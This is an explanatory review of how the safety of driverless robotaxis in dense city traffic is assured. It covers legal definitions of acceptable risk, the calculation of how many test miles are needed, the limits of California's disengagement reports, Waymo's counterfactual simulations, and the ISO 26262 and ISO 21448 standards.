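# Safety assurance of self-driving cars in dense city traffic: validation methods, standards and the limits of simulation evidence

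## What must be shown before a driverless car works in a crowded city?

In a driverless car, hardware and software do all the driving, and nobody aboard is ready to take over. Safety assurance means showing, with arguments and evidence that an outsider can check, that such a car is safe enough for public roads. The evidence comes from test drives, engineering standards, simulation and crash records. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much each kind can prove. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running driverless services in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

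A driverless car must be able to handle ordinary obstructions, such as a delivery van double-parked on a two-way shopping street. Ahead of the car, a cyclist is swinging out to pass the van, a bus is coming the other way, and a pedestrian hidden from the car's sensors is about to step into the road from in front of the van. The car must perceive the cyclist and the bus, and register that part of the road is hidden. It must predict whether the cyclist will cut back in, whether the bus driver will slow down, and whether the van will stay for ten seconds or ten minutes. It must then decide whether to pass the van or wait behind it. Waiting is legitimate, but a car that always waits will block the street.

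Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines time to collision on crossing paths as the distance from the car to the pedestrian's line of movement, divided by the car's speed. That gives 1.4 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h. If the car begins to brake half a second after the pedestrian appears, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops within about 9 metres at 30 km/h but needs about 21 metres at 50 km/h. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how fast the car was going before the pedestrian appeared, and a test that scored only the braking would miss that choice of speed.

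### The driving task and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can continuously perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The driving task covers steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the 2022 rules in March, separates operational functions (small continual corrections of steering and speed, and immediate reactions to avoid a crash) from tactical ones, such as deciding whether and when to overtake. Braking for the pedestrian is therefore an operational function, while deciding whether to pass the van is a tactical one.

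The stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the area, roads, weather and time of day for which the designers built the system. A company that keeps its cars out of snow need not show that they can drive in it, but must show that they can detect snow when it starts to fall. A narrow ODD makes the argument for safety easier, but any ODD that covers a city centre has to include double-parked vans.

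The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by level in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, because it also handles its own failures. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limits. Driverless taxis are Level 4.

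When a Level 4 system meets a fault or a situation beyond its limits, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the EU rules define as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Where the car stops matters a great deal in a city. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case, modelled on a real robotaxi crash, in which a car turning left across traffic finds that an oncoming driver is not slowing as it had calculated and makes an emergency stop in that driver's lane. The paper also cites robotaxis that stopped in the way of emergency crews.

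People outside the car can provide remote assistance by responding to requests from the ADS or suggesting a path while the ADS keeps driving. The EU rules, for example, allow a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes at a standstill, but not to drive. "Rider-only" driving takes place on public roads with no human driver or safety operator in the car, but it can include remote assistance. Rider-only miles therefore show how the car performs with its remote helpers, whereas test miles with a safety operator aboard include the actions of someone who may have prevented crashes.

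### Why dense traffic is hard to assure

The people around the van react to one another and to the car. The bus driver may brake if the car edges out, but may keep coming if it hesitates. A recording of the street therefore can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The possibilities also multiply quickly. If five road users each have three plausible next moves, there are 243 combinations, even before varying the timing or speeds.

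Better sensors only partly solve the problem of people hidden from the car's view. Designers have to estimate how likely it is that someone is standing in front of a parked van, and decide how much the car should slow down for that chance. A car that crept past every parked vehicle as though a child were behind it would be nearly useless as transport, so any usable design accepts some risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and that excessive caution gives up the mobility the vehicle is meant to provide.

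A driverless car must also cope with informal rules. Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with eye contact or a wave, which a car with no driver cannot return. People also break the formal rules in ways that everyone expects. Koopman and Widen list speeding, rolling stops, entering a junction just after the light turns red and crossing outside the crosswalk, and they want the automated driving system to allow for all of these. The car may also face a conflict between the written rule and the sensible act, for instance if passing a stopped van means crossing a solid centre line. German law requires an autonomous vehicle to comply with traffic rules by itself. Nolte and colleagues note that, if this requirement is read literally, a system could lose its permit over a single infraction. Human drivers in Germany can appeal to a general duty of careful and considerate conduct, and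 courts often decide afterwards whether it covered them, but a developer has to guess in advance what a court would decide.

A driverless car must also handle temporary changes to the street, such as roadworks that move the lanes or a police officer or firefighter who waves traffic through a red light. Under the draft safety principles in *Automated Vehicles*, a June 2026 consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, a self-driving car should comply with temporary restrictions, and should detect and respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure and another, in a separate incident, tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. A downtown street with a burst water main is probably harder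 to handle, because it has pedestrians and more kinds of road user than a freeway.

### Rival meanings of "safe enough"

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under this definition, a safe vehicle still carries some risk, which somebody has judged acceptable. Nolte and colleagues find this view of safety in the EU rules and in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but they find German law less consistent. One provision of the German ordinance on autonomous driving forbids any danger to life and limb, which would rule out driving altogether. Another allows the level of risk that is typical of local traffic, and a third calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

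"Unreasonable" still needs a definition. In the United States, the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety includes the phrase "unreasonable risk", as Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out in comments to the federal regulator. The regulator defines the phrase in practice mainly through its powers over defects and noncompliance. The EU's 2022 regulation is more explicit. It calls the overall risk to occupants and other road users unreasonable when it is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" that does a similar transport job in similar situations inside the ODD. The March 2026 amendment rewrote three of the neighbouring definitions but did not change this one. The regulation does not specify how well the human drives the manual vehicle. Nolte and colleagues attribute to it a comparison with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, but those adverbs, which would set the standard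 of driving, are not in the text.

A natural comparison is with human driving as it is, including drunk and distracted drivers. Koopman and Widen trace this standard, known as a positive risk balance, to a German ethics commission of 2017, which held that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. In a joint paper published by BMW Group, carmakers and suppliers took as their goal demonstrating a positive risk balance against average human performance.

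The idea is attractive but hard to apply. Nobody has agreed how large the improvement must be. Koopman and Widen cite one influential argument for deploying cars that are 10% better than human drivers. They also cite a study in which people would tolerate a car four to five times as safe but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. The human baseline also varies by road. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest, so a careless choice of comparison can create or erase the whole margin. Differences in equipment can also distort the comparison. If a new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and the average human's twelve-year-old car does not, the robotaxi could have a better safety record even if its ADS drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

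Britain has chosen a different comparison, the careful and competent driver. The 2024 Act requires at least that level of safety, and the Department for Transport proposes to set the standard at that level. It counts as higher than the average driver's because it excludes people who are impaired, distracted or careless. The Department quotes the UN regulation on automated driving as similarly requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver." Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a parallel UN text, which a working party adopted in draft in January 2026, combines that requirement with freedom from unreasonable risk.

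Nobody can look up how often careful and competent drivers crash, because ordinary crash statistics do not sort drivers that way. The Department's call for evidence produced no clear definition of such a driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering its own definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In May 2026 the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, whether through a reference driver (a model of a competent human's response) or through a set of behaviours. This is a sensible way to get a rule adopted, but it means that two manufacturers could satisfy the same requirement by methods that do not agree.

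Some critics think the careful and competent driver standard is too low. *Ten Times Safer*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls for a tenfold improvement on human driving overall, and for performance no worse than human driving in any single operational design domain (ODD). It argues against the careful and competent standard by citing the more than 40,000 deaths that human driving caused in 2023. But that total includes crashes by drunk and inattentive drivers, whom the standard excludes, so it is a stronger argument against using the average driver as a benchmark. The essay's second condition is more persuasive, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in a particular neighbourhood.

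A fleet of self-driving cars can reduce total road deaths and still put one group of people at higher risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but in which every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They concede that the example may be too specific to be likely, but it shows that a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause, is necessary but not sufficient. A European Commission ethics report of 2020 had already recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls. The British draft would have self-driving cars avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which seems to allow a proportionate one. The stricter rule is hard to check for small groups, because the smaller the group, the more miles it takes to find out whether its members are worse off. For blind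 pedestrians in one city, that could take many years.

Koopman and Widen add the condition that the car must not drive negligently, which no average safety record can satisfy. Courts do not excuse drivers for running a red light on the grounds that they have saved lives elsewhere. If the car on the shopping street passed the van at 50 km/h and hit the pedestrian, the fleet's excellent record would not determine whether the car had driven negligently.

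### Evidence before release and after it

A company has to decide whether to release the car before it has much of a record to compare with any of these bars. It has to predict how the car will behave once nobody inside can correct it, based on test drives with a safety operator, track tests, simulation runs and audits against engineering standards. The record of rider-only miles and crashes is far more direct evidence, but it builds up after release.

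This is largely why the Department for Transport declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British deployments will be too small to support statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term, and the minister will not have the collision figures when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft principles rely instead on behaviours that testers can observe, and the Department expects that cars that behave like careful drivers will also improve road safety. That is plausible, but it remains an assumption until there is enough collision data to test it.

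It takes a very long time to build a driving record that can support claims about deaths. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo has since published 271.3 million rider-only miles. At the US rate, that distance would involve between three and four deaths, which is still a small number to base a claim about fatal crashes on. Injuries and property damage are much more common, so useful evidence about them accumulates sooner, and the Department already considers Waymo's results better than an average driver's.

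Even a long driving record is an imperfect guide to future safety, because its miles come from many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use. Human drivers also mostly fail one at a time, whereas every car in a fleet shares the same ADS, and a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic signals can affect hundreds of cars in the same hour. Koopman and Widen warn that such an event could invalidate a forecast that treats failures as random and independent. The UN rules of June 2026 accordingly require manufacturers to demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and then to monitor and report its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The relevance of a record also depends on where the cars were driven. The British draft calls for any comparison with human drivers to use data from comparable locations and circumstances, so Waymo's American miles would support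 only a prediction about how its cars would perform in London.

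## What can test miles and disengagement counts prove?

Driving a driverless car a long way and counting its crashes is a poor way to show that it rarely causes deaths. Human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before a record with no deaths means much. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated that distance.

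### The miles problem

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. If its true death rate is r per mile, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the developer needs that chance to be no higher than 5%. In other words, a fleet as dangerous as r would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of getting this far without a death. Solving for the distance gives:

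n = −ln(0.05) / r, or roughly 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock set r to the 2013 US death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated a required distance of 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The current death rate is almost the same. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, the required distance is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to about 303 million miles, though one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. Koopman and Widen's figure of one death per 74 million miles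 equals 1.35 per 100 million, but the rate has fallen since.

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are very close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's formula, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Their version for records with deaths raises the distance to about 430 million miles for one death and about 570 million for two. Even a record with no deaths would only support the claim that the fleet is no worse than the average of all American driving, which includes drunk drivers.

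Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is:

n = λ × (1.645 / (h − λ))²

Here λ is the fleet's rate, h is the human rate and 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The required distance is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a gap only just larger than chance could plausibly produce. The developer would still have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because bad luck could push the fleet's count above 43. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. If the fleet is only 5% better, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

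The distances are much shorter for injuries and crashes, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a record with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
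| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These are best cases. They treat the human rate as exactly known, but Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The human rate also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so the benchmark may be out of date after a fleet has been tested for a decade.

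Young (2020) is more optimistic, calculating in *Automated Driving System Safety* that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China typically need only millions of miles to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. Young's figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because Swedish drivers have so few fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is also in the millions. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, since a fleet that kills nobody is much easier to tell apart from human drivers than one that is 20% better.

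A regulator could also require less proof of safety. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. They also suggest that fewer miles might be enough if the public accepted cars that were probably safer than human drivers and at worst slightly more dangerous. Both are decisions about how much risk to take, which test driving can't settle.

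### New software and new streets

The calculation holds only if every mile tests the same car under the same conditions. Developers often change their software, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that such changes can require renewed evidence. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and gets a major update every two months, each version drives about 17 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate. The same 17 million miles would be quite informative about injuries.

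Most software updates leave most of the car's driving unchanged, so it would be silly to discard all the old test miles after each one. But a small change to how the car predicts cyclists could matter a great deal on a shopping street and hardly at all on an empty one. The mileage total doesn't show which old miles still count, so the developer has to argue that from knowledge of the software.

Moving to a new place raises the same problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and deployment, wants to know which software version a company is running so that it can track risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). It also requires a revised application when a company testing driverless cars wants to add a new area or type of road. California also restricted Waymo by type of road when it banned the company's cars from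 state freeways, as Kelety reported for the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules, requires at least 50,000 test miles with a safety operator before a company can apply to test ordinary cars without one. An average human driver has about a 91% chance of driving that far without a reported crash. If the automated car also has no reported crashes over that distance, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is more than 30 times the human rate. The minimum therefore helps check that the company has tried its car throughout the intended area, but it has almost no value as statistical proof.

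### Adding miles to what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A group of researchers whose paper is in the archive of City, University of London finds this unrealistic. One of them explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that people could justify before it began.

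With Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability based on earlier evidence and updates it as miles accumulate. In a hypothetical case, the engineering evidence leaves two possibilities: the car's death rate equals the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, or it is a tenth of that. Every mile without a death makes the lower rate more likely. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of the lower rate reaches 95% after about 75 million miles without a death. One who starts at 50% needs about 297 million, more than the simple formula required.

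Prior evidence can cut the required distance by a factor of four or not at all, depending on how good it is. The mailing-list message says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The group's later work extends the method to changes in the car or its use. This is the right way to treat software updates, because the old version's record becomes part of the prior evidence for the new one. But my hypothetical assessors would still have to defend their 90% or 50%, and a company that wants to launch has a motive to choose the higher number.

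Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the published methods for reducing road testing, in a project funded by the supplier Continental. They found that every method had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft international specification which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems, which a human supervises throughout. They note that the usual calculation gives unachievable distances at higher levels of automation, so the draft figure looks more like a judgement about what companies can afford than a calculated result.

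### What California counts as a disengagement

If crashes are too rare to measure during testing, a developer can count something more frequent. The best-known example is the disengagement, a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year.

California does not require companies to report every switch from autonomous to manual mode. The definition of disengagement in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, as it stood in January 2025, covers two main cases: the system detects a failure of the technology, or safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. The second case depends on judgement. The driver has about a second to decide whether to take control, and the company, which compiles the report, then has to decide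 whether safety required it.

Test cars in California covered more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest published year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was about twice the 4,498,066 miles of the year before, which the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) had described as a sharp fall from over 9 million. The totals exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and driving under a deployment permit, so they miss the commercial service that most people would want to know about.

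The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people compare them anyway. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published these figures for 2025 in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
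| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars, which Uber plans to use for robotaxis, averaged about 700 miles between disengagements. Consumer Watchdog wrongly concluded that they could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than that. The table also shows Zoox driving three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the gap doesn't show that Zoox's cars are three times safer.

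For example, suppose two firms each test a car for 100,000 miles on the same streets. Without operators stepping in, firm A's car would crash twice and firm B's five times. Firm A tells its operators to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They prevent both crashes but also step in 98 times when the car would have coped, so the firm reports 100 disengagements. Firm B's operators intervene less readily. They prevent four of the five crashes and step in needlessly 16 times, so the firm reports 20 disengagements. Firm B therefore reports five times as many miles per disengagement, even though its car had one actual crash and would crash two and a half times as often as firm A's without intervention.

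Differences in routes can distort the comparison in the same way, even if the operators are equally cautious. Say firm A's car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 10,000 in the suburbs, while firm B's needs takeovers twice as often in both places. If each firm drives 100,000 miles, with firm A doing 90% of its driving downtown and firm B only 10%, firm A reports 91 disengagements and firm B 38. Firm A has the better car but reports more than twice as many disengagements, because it tested mostly downtown, where testing was most useful. A company that expects the public to rank it by this number has a reason to choose easy streets. It also has a reason to discourage its operators from intervening, which is dangerous.

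### Simulating what the operator prevented

A takeover is more informative if someone can work out what would have happened without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt by Waymo to do this. It covered 6.1 million miles with safety operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour.

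For each disengagement, the team gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover, and simulated what the software would have done next. They used the version running at the time, because later versions had already been improved using lessons from those same events. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped the recorded position of any other road user.

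An overlap did not always mean a crash. In one example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind replays its recorded path and hits it, though a real driver would probably have braked. So where paths overlapped, the team replaced the recording with a model of how a person responds to a possible collision, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving.

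Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to a contact in simulation. There were 29 of these simulated contacts and 18 real ones. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although eight involved an actual or expected airbag deployment. In nearly all of them, another road user made a mistake or broke a traffic rule.

There was about one real contact every 340,000 miles, or one every 130,000 miles when simulated contacts are included. Counting only actual crashes with an operator aboard would therefore have missed more than half of the total. The percentages also imply at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones, and a narrower definition could give a much lower number.

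The weak point is Waymo's own model of other people, which for simplicity produced a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers differ in how quickly they notice things. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. They are most believable over the few seconds after a takeover, and less so if a cyclist, a bus driver and the car would have kept reacting to one another. Still, 29 events that the company had to examine one by one are far better evidence than a count of takeovers alone.

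### What replaces the count

California is replacing disengagement reports with other measures. The California DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, and by February 2026 the proposal included this change. The DMV adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in. Companies will report system failures, hard braking, crashes, miles driven and immobilizations (when a driverless car gets stuck).

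Most of these are harder to influence by telling operators to be bold or cautious. The version of the proposal that the DMV described in February 2026 defined a hard-braking event as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed. A computer can apply that test without human judgment. The proposal also extended the reporting of system failures and immobilizations to deployed cars, which the disengagement reports had left out.

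But the braking measure applied only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Many downtown streets have lower limits, so the figures would often omit a car braking hard for a pedestrian who stepped out from in front of a parked van. The adopted rules also leave a gap in the new category of system failure, which they define as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including degraded performance. If an operator takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist while every part worked as designed, a company could plausibly decide that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition counted the same takeover if safety required it.

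That is the best reason to keep collecting disengagement reports. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required them from deployed cars as well, starting in July 2025, but deployed cars were still exempt in February 2026. The reports also describe where and under what conditions each takeover happened, and they let outsiders follow one company over time. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop could reflect harder routes, more cautious operators or worse software, but without the reports nobody outside the company would have known to look for a cause.

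The data would be more useful if companies had to report each safety-related takeover along with the software version, the type of street and a simulation of what would have happened without it. Regulators could then ask about the takeovers that prevented a crash, and operators could keep intervening as often as they liked without making their employer look bad.

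## What do the engineering standards require?

An assessor who already trusts a car's engineering needs fewer test miles to conclude that it is safe. Engineering standards are meant to provide much of that trust by setting out how manufacturers should look for and deal with hazards. Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most: ISO 26262 on faults, ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, ISO/PAS 8800 on machine-learned components, and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving as a whole.

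When a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing, the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers cases where every part works as built but the cameras lose the pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434, a separate cybersecurity standard, covers an attacker disabling the brakes.

### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 dates from 2011, and the current edition from 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning safety from hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems cause. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, goes through the process step by step. Engineers first describe what the system should do. They then list the ways it could malfunction and the traffic situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone, and rate each combination on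 three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure, or how often the car is in that situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability, or how easily an average driver could avoid the harm, runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

The sum of the three numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the later work has to be. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that goes off by mistake at level D and the failure of both rear lights at level A.

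A car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h can kill her, so the severity is S3. A city car meets people on crossings on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. The controllability depends on whether anyone is driving:

| Failure to brake for a pedestrian | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted car, driver can almost always brake in time | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
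| Assisted car, driver can usually brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Driverless car | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Driverless car, counting only people who step out from in front of a parked van, rated as uncommon | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

The controllability scale assumes a trained driver who is fit to drive, and a driverless car has no driver. Schildbach expects the rating to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general. A pedestrian could still jump back, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing the errors of automated driving systems, points out that other road users can often do little to control the event.

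In a US government study, *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) found that hazards to pedestrians and cyclists typically had higher severity and exposure ratings for city buses than for cars. The skill of trained bus drivers mostly offset this, so the final ratings were similar. Becker and colleagues warn that the offset may disappear at automation Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no trained driver aboard.

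Rating every hazard C3 is cautious, but it leaves only two scales to separate one hazard from another. Engineers can also lower the exposure rating by describing a situation more narrowly. In the last row of the table, this drops the driverless car from level D to level B, although the pedestrian is in just as much danger. Becker and colleagues found that the standard also has no guidance on situations that are rare in general but common on a particular route, such as a railway crossing on a bus line. Double-parked vans pose the same problem for a robotaxi that works only in a city centre.

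### What the strictest level demands

Each rated hazard leads to a safety goal, for example that no fault may leave the car unable to brake for a pedestrian. Every component that serves the goal inherits the goal's safety integrity level, unless engineers split the task between redundant components that are sufficiently independent.

For random hardware failures, Schildbach gives the level D target as 10 per billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one failure every 2.5 billion miles, about 27 times the average distance between deaths on American roads. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives a stricter limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation, less than one per billion hours.

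Software has no comparable target because it doesn't wear out. A bug is there from the start, and the same inputs can set it off in every car. Redundancy also helps less, since separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes, as Schildbach notes. ISO 26262 therefore controls software mainly through the way people develop it. This approach is sensible for a brake controller with a few thousand possible states, but much harder to apply to a driving system that depends on machine learning and changes every few weeks.

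Switching off a faulty system is a basic safety measure in ordinary cars, but it is unsafe in a moving driverless car. If an ordinary car's emergency-braking computer detects a fault in itself, it can switch off and leave the braking to the driver. A driverless car that did this could hit a pedestrian on a crossing, so it has to keep sensing, deciding and braking with part of the system broken, at least until it has stopped somewhere safe. Schildbach criticised the first edition for assuming that switching off was safe, and expected the 2018 edition to address the problem.

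### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 starts from a description of what the car should do and covers only departures from it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example that if the description doesn't say the car should slow for potholes, nobody will analyse its failure to slow. The paper describes how BMW developed and won approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, a far easier setting than a city street.

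ISO 26262 is even harder to apply to perception, because it calls for engineers to resolve each error they find. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement that the car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so enough testing will always reveal violations, and engineers would never finish resolving them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with such cases. It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the pedestrian on the crossing, the insufficiency could be a camera system that performs poorly in glare, and the triggering condition could be a low sun behind her. The same weakness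 would do no harm at noon. A gap in the specification could hurt her just as badly, for instance if the designers programmed the car to yield to people walking on the crossing but overlooked people who stop halfway.

Engineers judge these hazards with the same severity, exposure and controllability ratings. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so the problem of the missing driver carries over. The manufacturer then sets an acceptance criterion, which is the risk it will tolerate, and a validation target, which is the test result that would support a claim to have met the criterion. If the criterion allowed one dangerous failure to brake per 10 million kilometres, a matching target at 95% confidence would be about 30 million kilometres without such a failure.

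A worked example in ISO 21448 concerns the opposite mistake, an emergency-braking system that brakes when nothing is there. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the example limits such false alarms to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which engineers can estimate from traffic statistics. A city car needs limits on both errors, because if it brakes on weaker evidence of a person, it will miss fewer pedestrians but other drivers will hit it from behind more often.

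### The scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts traffic scenarios into four areas, depending on whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. A pedestrian crossing in daylight is probably known and safe. If a test shows that glare from a low sun stops the car from handling a pedestrian safely, that scenario is known and unsafe until engineers fix the problem. Other scenarios are safe although nobody has considered them. The worrying scenarios are the unknown unsafe ones, which the car would fail to handle safely and nobody has identified yet.

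To shrink that area, engineers first have to discover dangerous scenarios by analysing the weaknesses of the sensors and planning software, driving on real roads without a script, or running a fleet for a long time. They then have to make those scenarios safe by improving the system or restricting its use. For example, a company could add a sensor that copes with glare, or make the car approach crossings more slowly when the sun is low. The search continues after release, because ISO 21448 also requires companies that use the standard to monitor their cars in the field.

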